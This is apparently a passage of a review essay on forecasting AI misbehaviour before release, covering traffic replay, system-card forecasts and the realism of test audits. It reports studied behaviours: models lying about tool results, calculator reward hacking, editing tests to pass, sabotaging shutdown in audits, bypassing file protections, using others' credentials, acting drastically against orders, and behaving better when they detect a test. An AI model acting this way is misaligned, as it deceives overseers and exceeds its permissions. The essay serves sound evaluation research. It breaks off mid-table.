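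The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 come from each of the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deployments, and 700,000 come from GPT-5.4's second and third weeks of deployment. Of the 20 behaviours, 11 are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern honesty. They include lying about tools (misstating or inventing what a tool returned), fabricated facts (stating something as true when the model's reasoning indicates it isn't) and confirmation hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task).

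GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses both before and after release, so the forecast can look accurate even if the grader is too strict or too lenient, as long as it errs the same way both times. The study tests whether replay predicts how many responses the grader will flag, which is slightly easier than predicting how many are unsafe.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. The team revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but fixed them before looking at the outcomes.

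### Which way a rate will move

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care less about exact rates than about whether the new model will be worse than the old one. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's hard prompts, real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Both methods cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 cases over the three releases. In 13 of these cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts in 7.

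For example, the rate of help with violent crime fell from 24.9 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 15.9 with GPT-5.4. The replayed rate also fell, from 26.2 to 15.9, but the failure rate on the hard prompts rose from 2.1% to 2.9%. Replay predicted the wrong direction only once, for sexual content in the change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The replayed rate fell by a third, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. The hard prompts also predicted the wrong direction in that case.

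Extremism accounts for three of the hard prompts' six misses. All four models passed every hard extremism prompt, so the hard prompts predicted no change each time, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10, which is too few cases to say how large replay's advantage is. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less, replay was right in 8 and the hard prompts in 9, although some of these changes were so small that their direction may be due to chance.

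Replay covers more behaviours with less work than hard prompts do, because a developer can use one random sample of traffic for all of them. Hard prompts require a new set for each behaviour, and OpenAI had none for the honesty behaviours in this comparison. Across all 20 behaviours, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

### How close the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compare a forecast with the realised rate using the multiplicative error, the larger of the two divided by the smaller. A forecast of 10 has an error of 2 whether the realised rate is 5 or 20. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so they add half a case to each count, turning $K$ flagged responses out of $N$ into a rate of $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$.

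The table gives rates per 100,000 responses for 10 of the 20 behaviours. The last column shows the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 will behave like GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of replay | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
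| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

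The forecast for lying about tools is the most impressive. The rate more than tripled with GPT-5.4, and replay predicted the new rate to within 5%. A developer who relied on the previous model's rate would have missed a large increase in one of the most common kinds of dishonesty.

Over all 20 behaviours, however, replay and assuming no change both had a median error of about 1.5. OpenAI also reports a median of 1.5 for its forecasts in general, and says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is more dangerous for a release decision than being too high.

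Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and realised rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of behaviour and release. This is weaker evidence for replay than it seems, because concealed uncertainty is always far more common than extremism, and any forecaster who knows roughly how common each behaviour is will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 when replay is the forecast and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used instead.

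The test that the team had registered in advance used a different score, the average negative log-likelihood:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the forecast, $N$ the number of graded responses and $K$ the number flagged. A lower score is better, and the best possible forecast is the rate that actually occurs. For 11 of the 20 behaviours, replay scored better than assuming no change from the previous model's rates, but its mean score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so the test gives no evidence that replay forecasts more accurately.

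This score gives much more weight to common behaviours. An error of a factor of two is penalised about a hundred times as heavily for a behaviour with a rate of 300 per 100,000 as for one with a rate of 3. Fabricated facts therefore had a large effect on the result, and replay has the better mean score if we exclude them. There is some reason to distrust the result for fabricated facts, because OpenAI suspected in the GPT-5.5 system card that removing personal details from conversations was causing false flags for this behaviour. But excluding a behaviour after seeing that it spoils the result is also a use of designer discretion, and excluding lying about tools instead would make replay look much worse.

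Replay did better against an assumption of no change on the behaviours whose rates changed most. It had the smaller multiplicative error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that large changes matter most. However, this split favours replay, because assuming no change is necessarily wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every behaviour in the first group, and nobody knows before release which behaviours will be in that group.

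Replay more clearly outperformed the hard prompts. To forecast from hard prompts, the team fitted a line for each behaviour relating the logarithms of the hard-prompt and real failure rates, using data from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 did not fail on any hard prompt about non-violent crime, which gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and replay had forecast 12.0. Replay scored better for six of the nine behaviours, with a p-value of 0.047. The team does not treat this result as confirmatory because it had corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

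### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

GPT-5.1 was the first model to show calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the training was meant to encourage. The OpenAI team knows of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. Its automated audit would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1's replayed responses before release, which is encouraging, but the audit was retrospective and the behaviour was fairly common.

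The study's worst forecast was of how often GPT-5.4 would show the behavior. The real rate with GPT-5.2 was 11.0 per 100,000. Replay predicted a fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but the rate more than tripled to 35.2 after release. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

There are two places where such an error can arise. Users may bring different conversations to the new model than they brought to the old one, or the replay may not reproduce the conditions under which the real product runs. Williams and colleagues separate the two by running GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own deployment. This gives $r(5.4\to5.4)$, and the total error then splits into two factors:

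$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}=\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}$$

The first factor on the right compares the real product with a replay of the same model on the same traffic. Apart from chance, any difference must come from the environment, meaning the software, tools and settings around the model. The second factor holds the model and environment fixed and changes only the prefixes. These can differ because users ask different things, and because prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment contain answers from GPT-5.2 that GPT-5.4 might not have given.

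Williams and colleagues calculate that, with a perfect environment, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of about 21, so even if the prefixes contributed the full 2.5, the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8.

The team suspects the main cause was that it produced the replayed responses with different software from what serves real users, a problem it has since fixed. Calculator hacking would be especially sensitive to such a difference because it involves a tool. If the browser is missing or works differently in the replay, the model has less opportunity or reason to misuse it. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about its real rate in replays of public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those conversations were with much older models, so the behaviour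 does not seem to depend on anything peculiar to conversations with GPT-5.1.

This limits what a fitted generator could achieve. At best, it would reproduce the new model's traffic exactly, and $r(5.4\to5.4)$ already uses that traffic. An evaluator with perfect inputs would still have underestimated calculator hacking at least eightfold. Fixing only the inputs could also make a forecast worse. Suppose the environment halves the measured failure rate, while using old prefixes instead of new traffic doubles it. The two errors cancel, and the forecast is correct. With perfect inputs, the forecast would be half the real rate.

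The environment mattered less among the smaller errors, where better inputs could still help. Successive GPT-5 models also served much the same users through much the same product, which kept the traffic fairly stable. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well replay would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, if a new model could run for hours on its own, users would bring it tasks that no old prefix contains.

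Part of the prefix error may have come from using old data. For most behaviours, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than between models, though the largest changes were between models. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from a long stretch of past traffic, and they now think the most recent traffic might have worked better. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, so the variation does not come from users alone.

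### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has published such forecasts in several system cards, but they are hard to compare, as the figures for harassment show. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published with the model, estimated that 99.9534% of responses would not violate the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI then revised its software to make the replay more realistic, which lowered the forecast to 36.5. The actual rate was 63.4, so the revision made the harassment forecast less accurate.

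OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 for GPT-5.5. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gave a figure of 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. Almost none of this more than sixfold drop can be due to the new model, because the same card compares replays of both models on the same traffic and reports significant changes for only two kinds of disallowed content, neither of which is harassment. Most of the drop must therefore come from changes in the traffic, the software or the grading.

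These changes also prevented a check of the April forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says its replay software had changed too much to compare them fairly with the model's real rates, and it promises to make such checks possible in future. Of these forecasts, only those in the GPT-5.4 study have a full published comparison so far.

The GPT-5.6 card measures the environment error by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own traffic. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content, most of which could be due to chance, and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several errors were too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking in the replay. Given the experience with GPT-5.4, this is reassuring only if the improved software reproduces calculator hacking in models known to do it.

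OpenAI now bases its main forecasts on the ratio between the replayed rates of the new and old models. That ratio stays correct even if the environment hides half of both models' failures and so makes both rates too low. Comparing GPT-5.4's replayed rates with GPT-5.2's real rates instead forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold for eight behaviours, but for three of them (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) the real rate moved the other way. For harassment, the two models' replayed rates were almost equal, at 37.6 and 36.5, so their ratio correctly suggested little change.

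However, the ratio is wrong if the environment affects the two models differently. It also doesn't measure how common the behaviour is, which a developer has to know to decide whether the rate is tolerable.

On this basis, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer harmful mental-health responses. It also expected the model to misrepresent its completed work about 30% less often and to conceal uncertainty about 10% less often. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time. It did not correct for testing about 20 behaviours at once, so one or two significant changes could be false alarms.

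OpenAI also replays the work of its internal coding agents, with another model simulating the tools. In this setting, the most serious flags that occur in practice are for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The replay suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's real internal use. This is a second successful check after the fact, but it covers only the relative change, and OpenAI did not publish rates for the real traffic.

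For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags of this severity, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. OpenAI regards the result as a sign of the risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for outside users, whose tasks differ.

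All of these forecasts come from OpenAI and concern its own models. Outsiders can neither repeat nor check them without OpenAI's private traffic.

### Replaying old public conversations

Outsiders can instead replay conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed to have them published in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last response. They then compared the rates of flagged responses with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

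Forecasts from WildChat had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. If a behaviour's real rate were 30 per 100,000, an average miss would give a forecast of about 12 or 73 from WildChat, and about 17 or 53 from the recent data. Individual errors vary a good deal. In a companion blog post, Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, a factor of about 11.

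Some figures in the blog post differ from those in the paper, mainly because Sheahan and Carroll tested two more models, GPT-5 and the older o3. The blog post's list of behaviours also includes biological risk and omits sexual content involving minors. Outside evaluators usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the blog post, so in both versions outsiders lose some accuracy but not most of it. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it about tripled, probably because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing them.

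A forecaster should not expect a typical agentic rate to be off by a factor of 37, even though errors were reported to be about 37 times as large for the six agentic behaviours. The blog post gives an average error of 3.6 for eight misaligned behaviours, including these six. A multiplicative error cannot be below 1, so if the six had an average 37 times that of the other behaviours, the average for all eight would be at least 28. The two figures must therefore use different kinds of average, and a few enormous errors probably account for most of the larger one. The direction of the finding is sound, because Sheahan and Carroll confirm with a separate likelihood score that the agentic forecasts were significantly worse.

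The econometric prediction was that rankings would not carry over from one data source to another, and the WildChat evidence on this is mixed. Williams and colleagues found that, using WildChat, one could identify the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models separately for each behaviour, the WildChat and real rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. So the order of the models partly carries over, but not well enough to decide between two similar ones.

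The rates carried over fairly well, probably because many failures depend more on the model than on the input. If so, $q(x)$ is similar for most inputs, and a test set with the wrong mix of inputs still gives roughly the right rate. For example, ordinary chat gave a model as many chances in 2023 as in 2026 to claim experiences it never had. But a model can lie about a tool's output only when it has a reason to use a tool, and WildChat contains few such occasions. About 67% of the conversations in the sample have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

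The result also may not extend to other companies' models. WildChat's users were talking to earlier versions of ChatGPT, and Williams and colleagues point out that the dataset may suit OpenAI's models better than others. Outsiders can't test this without another company's private traffic.

### Replay beside generated conversations

Sheahan and Carroll compared WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which a language model writes whole conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. They had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts, asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any response it considered misaligned, and compared the resulting ranking with published Petri scores. The two rankings had 11 models in common and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

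The agreement is surprising because Petri tests for deception and sabotage, while many WildChat prompts are trivial. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is right. Ordinary failures may reveal a general tendency that also shows up in extreme situations, or Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on ordinary failures such as complying too readily. General progress may also contribute, since any two reasonable measures will rank models similarly over a long enough period if newer models do better on both.

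Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing that grader with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

The comparison also provides little evidence about fitted generators. Petri's conversations follow instructions about what to provoke rather than imitating a sample of real traffic, and a ranking of models is not an estimate of how often they fail. Neither Williams and colleagues nor Sheahan and Carroll tested replay against a generator fitted to the same conversations, so their results don't show whether replay does at least as well. OpenAI could test this with data it already has by fitting a generator to GPT-5.2's conversations, running GPT-5.4 on the generated inputs in the same environment as the replay, and comparing both forecasts with the rates it has measured.

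## Whether judges can tell generated test conversations from real ones

Few developers have published forecasts that anyone can check against real traffic. Researchers more often test whether a judge, usually a language model, can tell generated conversations from real ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so the test could understate how often the model behaves unsafely, even if the mix of inputs was right.

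Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read full transcripts of the model's conversations and classify each as real traffic or a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. The evaluations ranged from competition mathematics to scenarios that tempt a model to scheme against its developers. The classifier relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The production conversations it mistook for tests were mostly ones in which users tried out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

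Suppose a model suspected a test in exactly the transcripts that this detector flags, and misbehaved only in the others. It could then misbehave in about 95% of real conversations but at most 1.1% of test ones. If the inputs were otherwise equally risky, the tests would understate its failure rate by a factor of at least 86. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.2 behaves this way, and it mentioned the possibility of a test much less often when it wasn't asked about one. Its reasoning mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from such evaluations and 0.018% of production conversations.

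Replayed conversations looked much more like production conversations. The detector flagged them at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate, so it flagged at most about 14% of them. This was an easy case for replay, because GPT-5.2 was answering prefixes from its own deployment and everything before the last response was real. A generator that also writes the user's messages has more opportunities to produce text that can be recognized as generated.

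### The realism win rate

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) show a judge a test transcript and a real one together, explain that one of them is a test, and ask which is more realistic. They repeat this with many real transcripts. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript, so a win rate of 5% means the judge was right 95% of the time. A detector that reads one transcript at a time, by contrast, may flag many tests only because it flags most transcripts, including real ones.

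If the test transcripts came from the same distribution as the real ones, and the order within each pair was random, any judge would be wrong half the time, so parity is a win rate of 50%. A win rate far from 50% therefore shows that the two sets differ. A win rate near 50% shows only that this judge did not find a difference it could use, because a judge that picks at random would also produce 50% even if the sets differed.

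A win rate well above 50% also indicates a difference between the generated and real conversations. A judge that is wrong 83% of the time separates the two sets as well as one that is right 83% of the time, but it swaps the labels.

### Generators trained on real user prompts

Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program built the closest thing to a fitted generator for chat. They took the first user message from many WildChat conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a short description of each. One user asked, in a single hurried line, for discussion questions in Tagalog about the padrino system. The description mentioned a request for educational questions in a non-English language about a culturally specific topic.

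They then used three base models, which have learned to continue text but not to act as assistants, to generate the user's message from its description. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 200,000 pairs of descriptions and messages, and DeepSeek V3.1 on 20,000. Llama 3.1 405B had no extra training. Instead, the researchers gave it many example pairs in its prompt, followed by a new description, a technique known as many-shot prompting.

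Claude Opus 4.5 compared each of 100 WildChat messages kept out of training with a generated message that had the same description, and had to pick the real one. It mistook messages from all three generators for real ones much more often than it did messages from Haiku 4.5, even when Haiku also had many examples to imitate. Training a model as an assistant may make it worse at writing like a user, though Haiku also differs from the base models in other ways. The two trained generators followed the descriptions more closely than the many-shot one.

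All three generators did worse on 45 prompts that one of the researchers had written to a coding agent. The messages they generated were less realistic and matched the descriptions less often. DeepSeek did best, though with wide error bars, and the many-shot generator did poorly. A generator fitted to public chats is therefore a doubtful source of test inputs for a coding product.

The researchers also tried a method close to the econometricians'. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B against each other, much like the generator and discriminator of an original GAN, without the Wasserstein critic. Training was unstable and never converged. They gave up quickly because their simpler generators already worked well enough, so the failure is only weak evidence against adversarial training for text.

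Next, the researchers gave the many-shot generator to the auditor, the model that writes Petri's test conversations. The auditor could send the generator a description, receive several candidate messages and choose one to send to the model under test. They ran ten audits in each of five scenarios about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared the transcripts with 25 WildChat conversations whose users were in unusual or vulnerable situations.

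The win rate of the first user message rose from 23% to 47%, but whole audits became no harder to distinguish from real conversations. To find out why, the researchers used another model to extract the grounds for suspicion from the judge's reasoning. Unrealistic user behaviour was among them in 21% of cases without the generator and 7% with it. Two other grounds remained common: a tidy story in which the user's situation escalates step by step, and harmful subject matter that looked chosen to test the model.

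When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it often also cited harmful content, so this complaint partly reflects a bias toward labeling harmful conversations as tests. It rarely cited a tidy, escalating story in those cases, which suggests that this pattern does distinguish audits from real chats. The researchers concluded that better individual messages would not fix the problem, and suggested working on the scenarios and the structure of the conversation.

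The study also shows which part of a generator the judge tests. Write $P(d)$ for how often the description $d$ occurs in the test set and $G(x\mid d)$ for the chance that the generator turns it into the message $x$. Then

$$G(x)=\sum_d P(d)\,G(x\mid d)$$

The researchers fitted only the second factor. In the test on single messages, every description came from a real message, so the mix of topics was right by construction and the judge could use only the wording to tell generated messages from real ones. In the audits, the auditor wrote the descriptions to suit a scenario that a designer had chosen. Even if such a generator imitated users perfectly, the designer could still decide how many charged chats the test contains.

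### Real files in coding audits

Kissane and colleagues changed the setting of the conversation rather than the user's messages. In an ordinary Petri audit of a coding agent, the auditor has to invent the system prompt, the tools and every file the agent opens. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt.

Their main test used five scenarios, each with ten audits. The user asks the agent to fix a failing test without changing the test, but the test contains a condition that no change to the code can satisfy. An agent that edits the test anyway is reward hacking. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, tested model and judge, and the real transcripts were 25 of the first author's own coding sessions. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge flagged transcripts as too clean much less often, but flagged inconsistent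 tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had to track a more complicated environment.

The hack rate did not change significantly, but the experiment cannot establish that Sonnet 4.5 hacks tests at the same rate whether or not it suspects an audit. With 50 audits per condition and a hack rate near one half, only a change of about 20 percentage points or more would have been significant. The judge also still recognised two-thirds of the improved audits, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain about its situation. In a repeat with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, the hack rate rose slightly in the more realistic audits, but the error bars were large.

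Real files helped much less when the scenario was implausible. In one audit, the agent learns that a newer model will soon replace it and can sabotage the shutdown script. With real files alone, the win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding real files to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3%.

The real transcripts in that audit included coding sessions as well as harmful requests and vulnerable users from WildChat. Kissane and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 compare these real transcripts with one another, and it consistently rated the harmful ones as the least realistic. A perfect copy of a harmful conversation would therefore score below 50% against this reference set. A score of 50% means the generated conversations are as realistic as the real ones only if both sets contain the same mix of situations. Gemini 3 Pro showed less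 of this bias, so how much to correct for it depends on the judge.

### Results near parity

The UK AI Security Institute has produced simulated coding sessions that models struggled to tell from real ones. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system prompt and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on top of Petri. They had a model summarise the tasks in the Institute staff's real Claude Code sessions, then ran those tasks in the simulation. Most of the models they tested identified the simulated transcript less than half the time, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

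The same models still recognised the institute's real safety tests, in which an agent could sabotage research at an AI company. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a fake-looking tool result, from suspicion caused by the task. They argue that the second kind need not spoil a test if the same tasks occur as often in deployment, because the model would be equally suspicious there. The judge does not check how often the tasks occur in deployment.

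OpenAI's tool simulator also approached parity. Coding agents can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and a developer cannot test an unreleased model on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 generate the tools' replies. They used about 120,000 internal coding tasks and showed a GPT-5.4 judge the shared history and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help.

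Williams and colleagues then gave the simulator the original transcript, so that an identical tool call could get an identical reply. They also gave it the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and replies, and read-only access to network services. With all four, the win rate was 49.5%. They had alternately improved the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, much as a GAN trains its two networks, so the result is more impressive than the same rate against an untuned judge.

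But GPT-5.4 had written the real final turn and GPT-5.5 the simulated one. An ideal judge could probably use the difference between the models even if the tool replies were perfect, so a score this close to 50% partly reflects the judge's limits. Williams and colleagues also ran a second check that is more informative for safety. They replayed GPT-5.4 on its own internal tasks with simulated tools and found rates of misaligned behaviour similar to those in the real data.

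Outside researchers can get a similar advantage from public coding sessions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut such sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them for up to three exchanges. They also measured the judge's win rate for the original sessions, as a baseline for transcripts known to be real. The originals scored 0.43 and the continuations 0.42, while audits the auditor wrote from scratch scored 0.29.

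A score of 0.43 is a better target than 0.50 here because the ten original sessions happened to look slightly less realistic to this judge than the 30 reference sessions. Ten of those 30 contained real misbehaviour, so the judge could not treat misbehaviour as proof of a test. The continuations had an advantage, though, because the judge also read the real part of the session before the cut. The judge and the auditor were the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a stronger judge might have done better.

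### When the auditor optimises for realism

More computation can also make audits look more real. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the auditor drafts each message or tool result several times. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and another copy picks the version that looks most like deployment. The table shows the results for a version with four parallel drafts and two rounds of criticism each. The tested model was also the judge. The last column shows the change in how concerning two other models rated its behaviour.

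| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, refined | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The win rates rose for every model but stayed well below 50%. In a separate experiment with a similar method, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 gave ordinary audits a win rate of 66% and refined ones 83%, so refinement moved the win rate further from 50%.

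Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran a test like the institute's, in which the auditor re-creates ordinary coding work. Even when they ran the tested model inside its developer's real coding software, no single technique reached a 20% win rate on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The institute had come close to 50% with older models. The transcripts and methods differ, but newer models are probably better at spotting simulations. If so, a win rate near 50% needs to be rechecked with each new generation of judges.

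Refinement also changed what the audits tested. Users became less openly malicious, put less pressure on the model and approached their request more gradually. In one scenario, the model is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. In the ordinary version, the first user bluntly asks for MDMA, and every model refuses. In the refined version, the site resembles a normal online store and the user wants sellers with good reviews. Sonnet 4.6 searched and returned a ranked list of sellers, then recognized its mistake a turn later.

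GPT-5.5's score fell instead, largely because its worst behaviour in ordinary audits was drastic action under pressure. Acting as a power station's monitoring system, it had found falsified emissions data and alerted a regulator against orders. In the refined audit, there was no such order and the station had not exceeded any limit, and GPT-5.5 reported its concerns through the approved channel. The fall in its score therefore partly reflects the absence of the conditions that had prompted drastic action. A judge also rated how well each audit kept to its assigned purpose, and the rating for GPT-5.5's audits fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

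Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a similar effect from a simpler filter, which makes the auditor rewrite implausible actions. The filter and more detailed scenarios together produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. Several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. When Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that some models had missed the planted opportunity to misbehave, which now came later and among more mundane material. A developer who saw only the lower rate of drastic steps could mistake this for better behaviour.

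### How fragile the win rate is

The order of the transcripts can affect the judge's answer. In experiments with ten Petri audits and ten WildChat conversations, another team found that judges favoured whichever transcript came second. Moving the audit from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. Random or balanced order removes this bias from the average, and both OpenAI and the UK institute randomised the order.

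Even with the order balanced, the judges' choices between pairs of transcripts did not match their ratings of single transcripts. When the same judges rated each transcript alone from 0 to 10, every audit scored below every real conversation, which would imply a win rate of 0%. In balanced pairs, the audits won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. Seeing two transcripts together apparently made the judges less reliable at telling audits from real conversations.

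The coding audits' 32.8% came from Sonnet 4.5 and lies within the range that the same judge gave to audits it could tell from real conversations without error, so the distance left to parity may be larger than it looks. The improvement from 4.6% is probably real, because both figures come from the same judge and reference set. In a small trial on shutdown and scheming audits made with the same library of real files, Opus 4.5 picked the audit as real in none of 50 pairs, even with the audit in the favoured second position.

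Ratings of single transcripts also have problems. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests, and that its ratings bunched around a few values. They prefer the win rate for tracking improvements but recommend using several measures. The critics largely agree, and add that users should balance the order in which the judge sees the transcripts. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the win rate was intransitive in some cases, meaning that a judge can prefer A to B and B to C but C to A. In such cases, a designer can't rank test sets on a single scale of how realistic the judge finds them.

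A designer can also raise the win rate by choosing among several test sets. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran several versions of each audit of Sonnet 4.6 and kept the one with the highest win rate. The versions they kept averaged 25.8% on the comparisons used to choose them, but only 17.6% on held-out comparisons. Anyone who reports the best of several test sets should score it on real transcripts that were not used to choose it.

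### Realism and frequency

Audits that look equally real can produce very different failure rates. Lim and Neo ran three scenarios on the same 100 coding sessions. In one, the agent's own login fails and a colleague's is available. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions. In another, a file the agent needs to edit is read-only, and the agent got around the protection in 87 to 94 sessions. The scenarios' average realism scores, relative to the original sessions, differed by less than 0.02. The realism scores therefore did not indicate which scenario would produce more failures, or how often either situation occurs in real work.

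When Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against editing read-only files to the project's instructions, two of the three models never bypassed the protection, and the third, Kimi K3, still did so in 13 sessions. Some real projects have such a rule and others don't, so a judge would have little reason to find either version less realistic. But the share of projects with the rule could change the measured rate of bypassing severalfold.

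The judge has almost no evidence about rare situations, such as the missing 0.02% slice in the earlier example. Most comparisons in these experiments used 10 to 50 real transcripts, and even a set of 50 would have only a 1% chance of including a conversation from that slice. Adding more judges would not help, because each compares individual transcripts, and the error is in how many transcripts of each kind the set contains.

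## Measured differences between generated and real users and text

Researchers look for errors in the mix of a test set, such as too few short messages or too many polite ones, by comparing whole collections of conversations and counting how often real and generated users behave in a given way. Quality scores can't replace these counts. In *ToolTurns* (2026), for example, an automated judge gave simulated users a higher average score than the reference conversations (0.851 against 0.772), partly because the simulated users wrote more and cooperated more.

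### Simulated customers

In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, a language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The table shows how GPT-4o, playing the customer, differed from the people.

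| Share of customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
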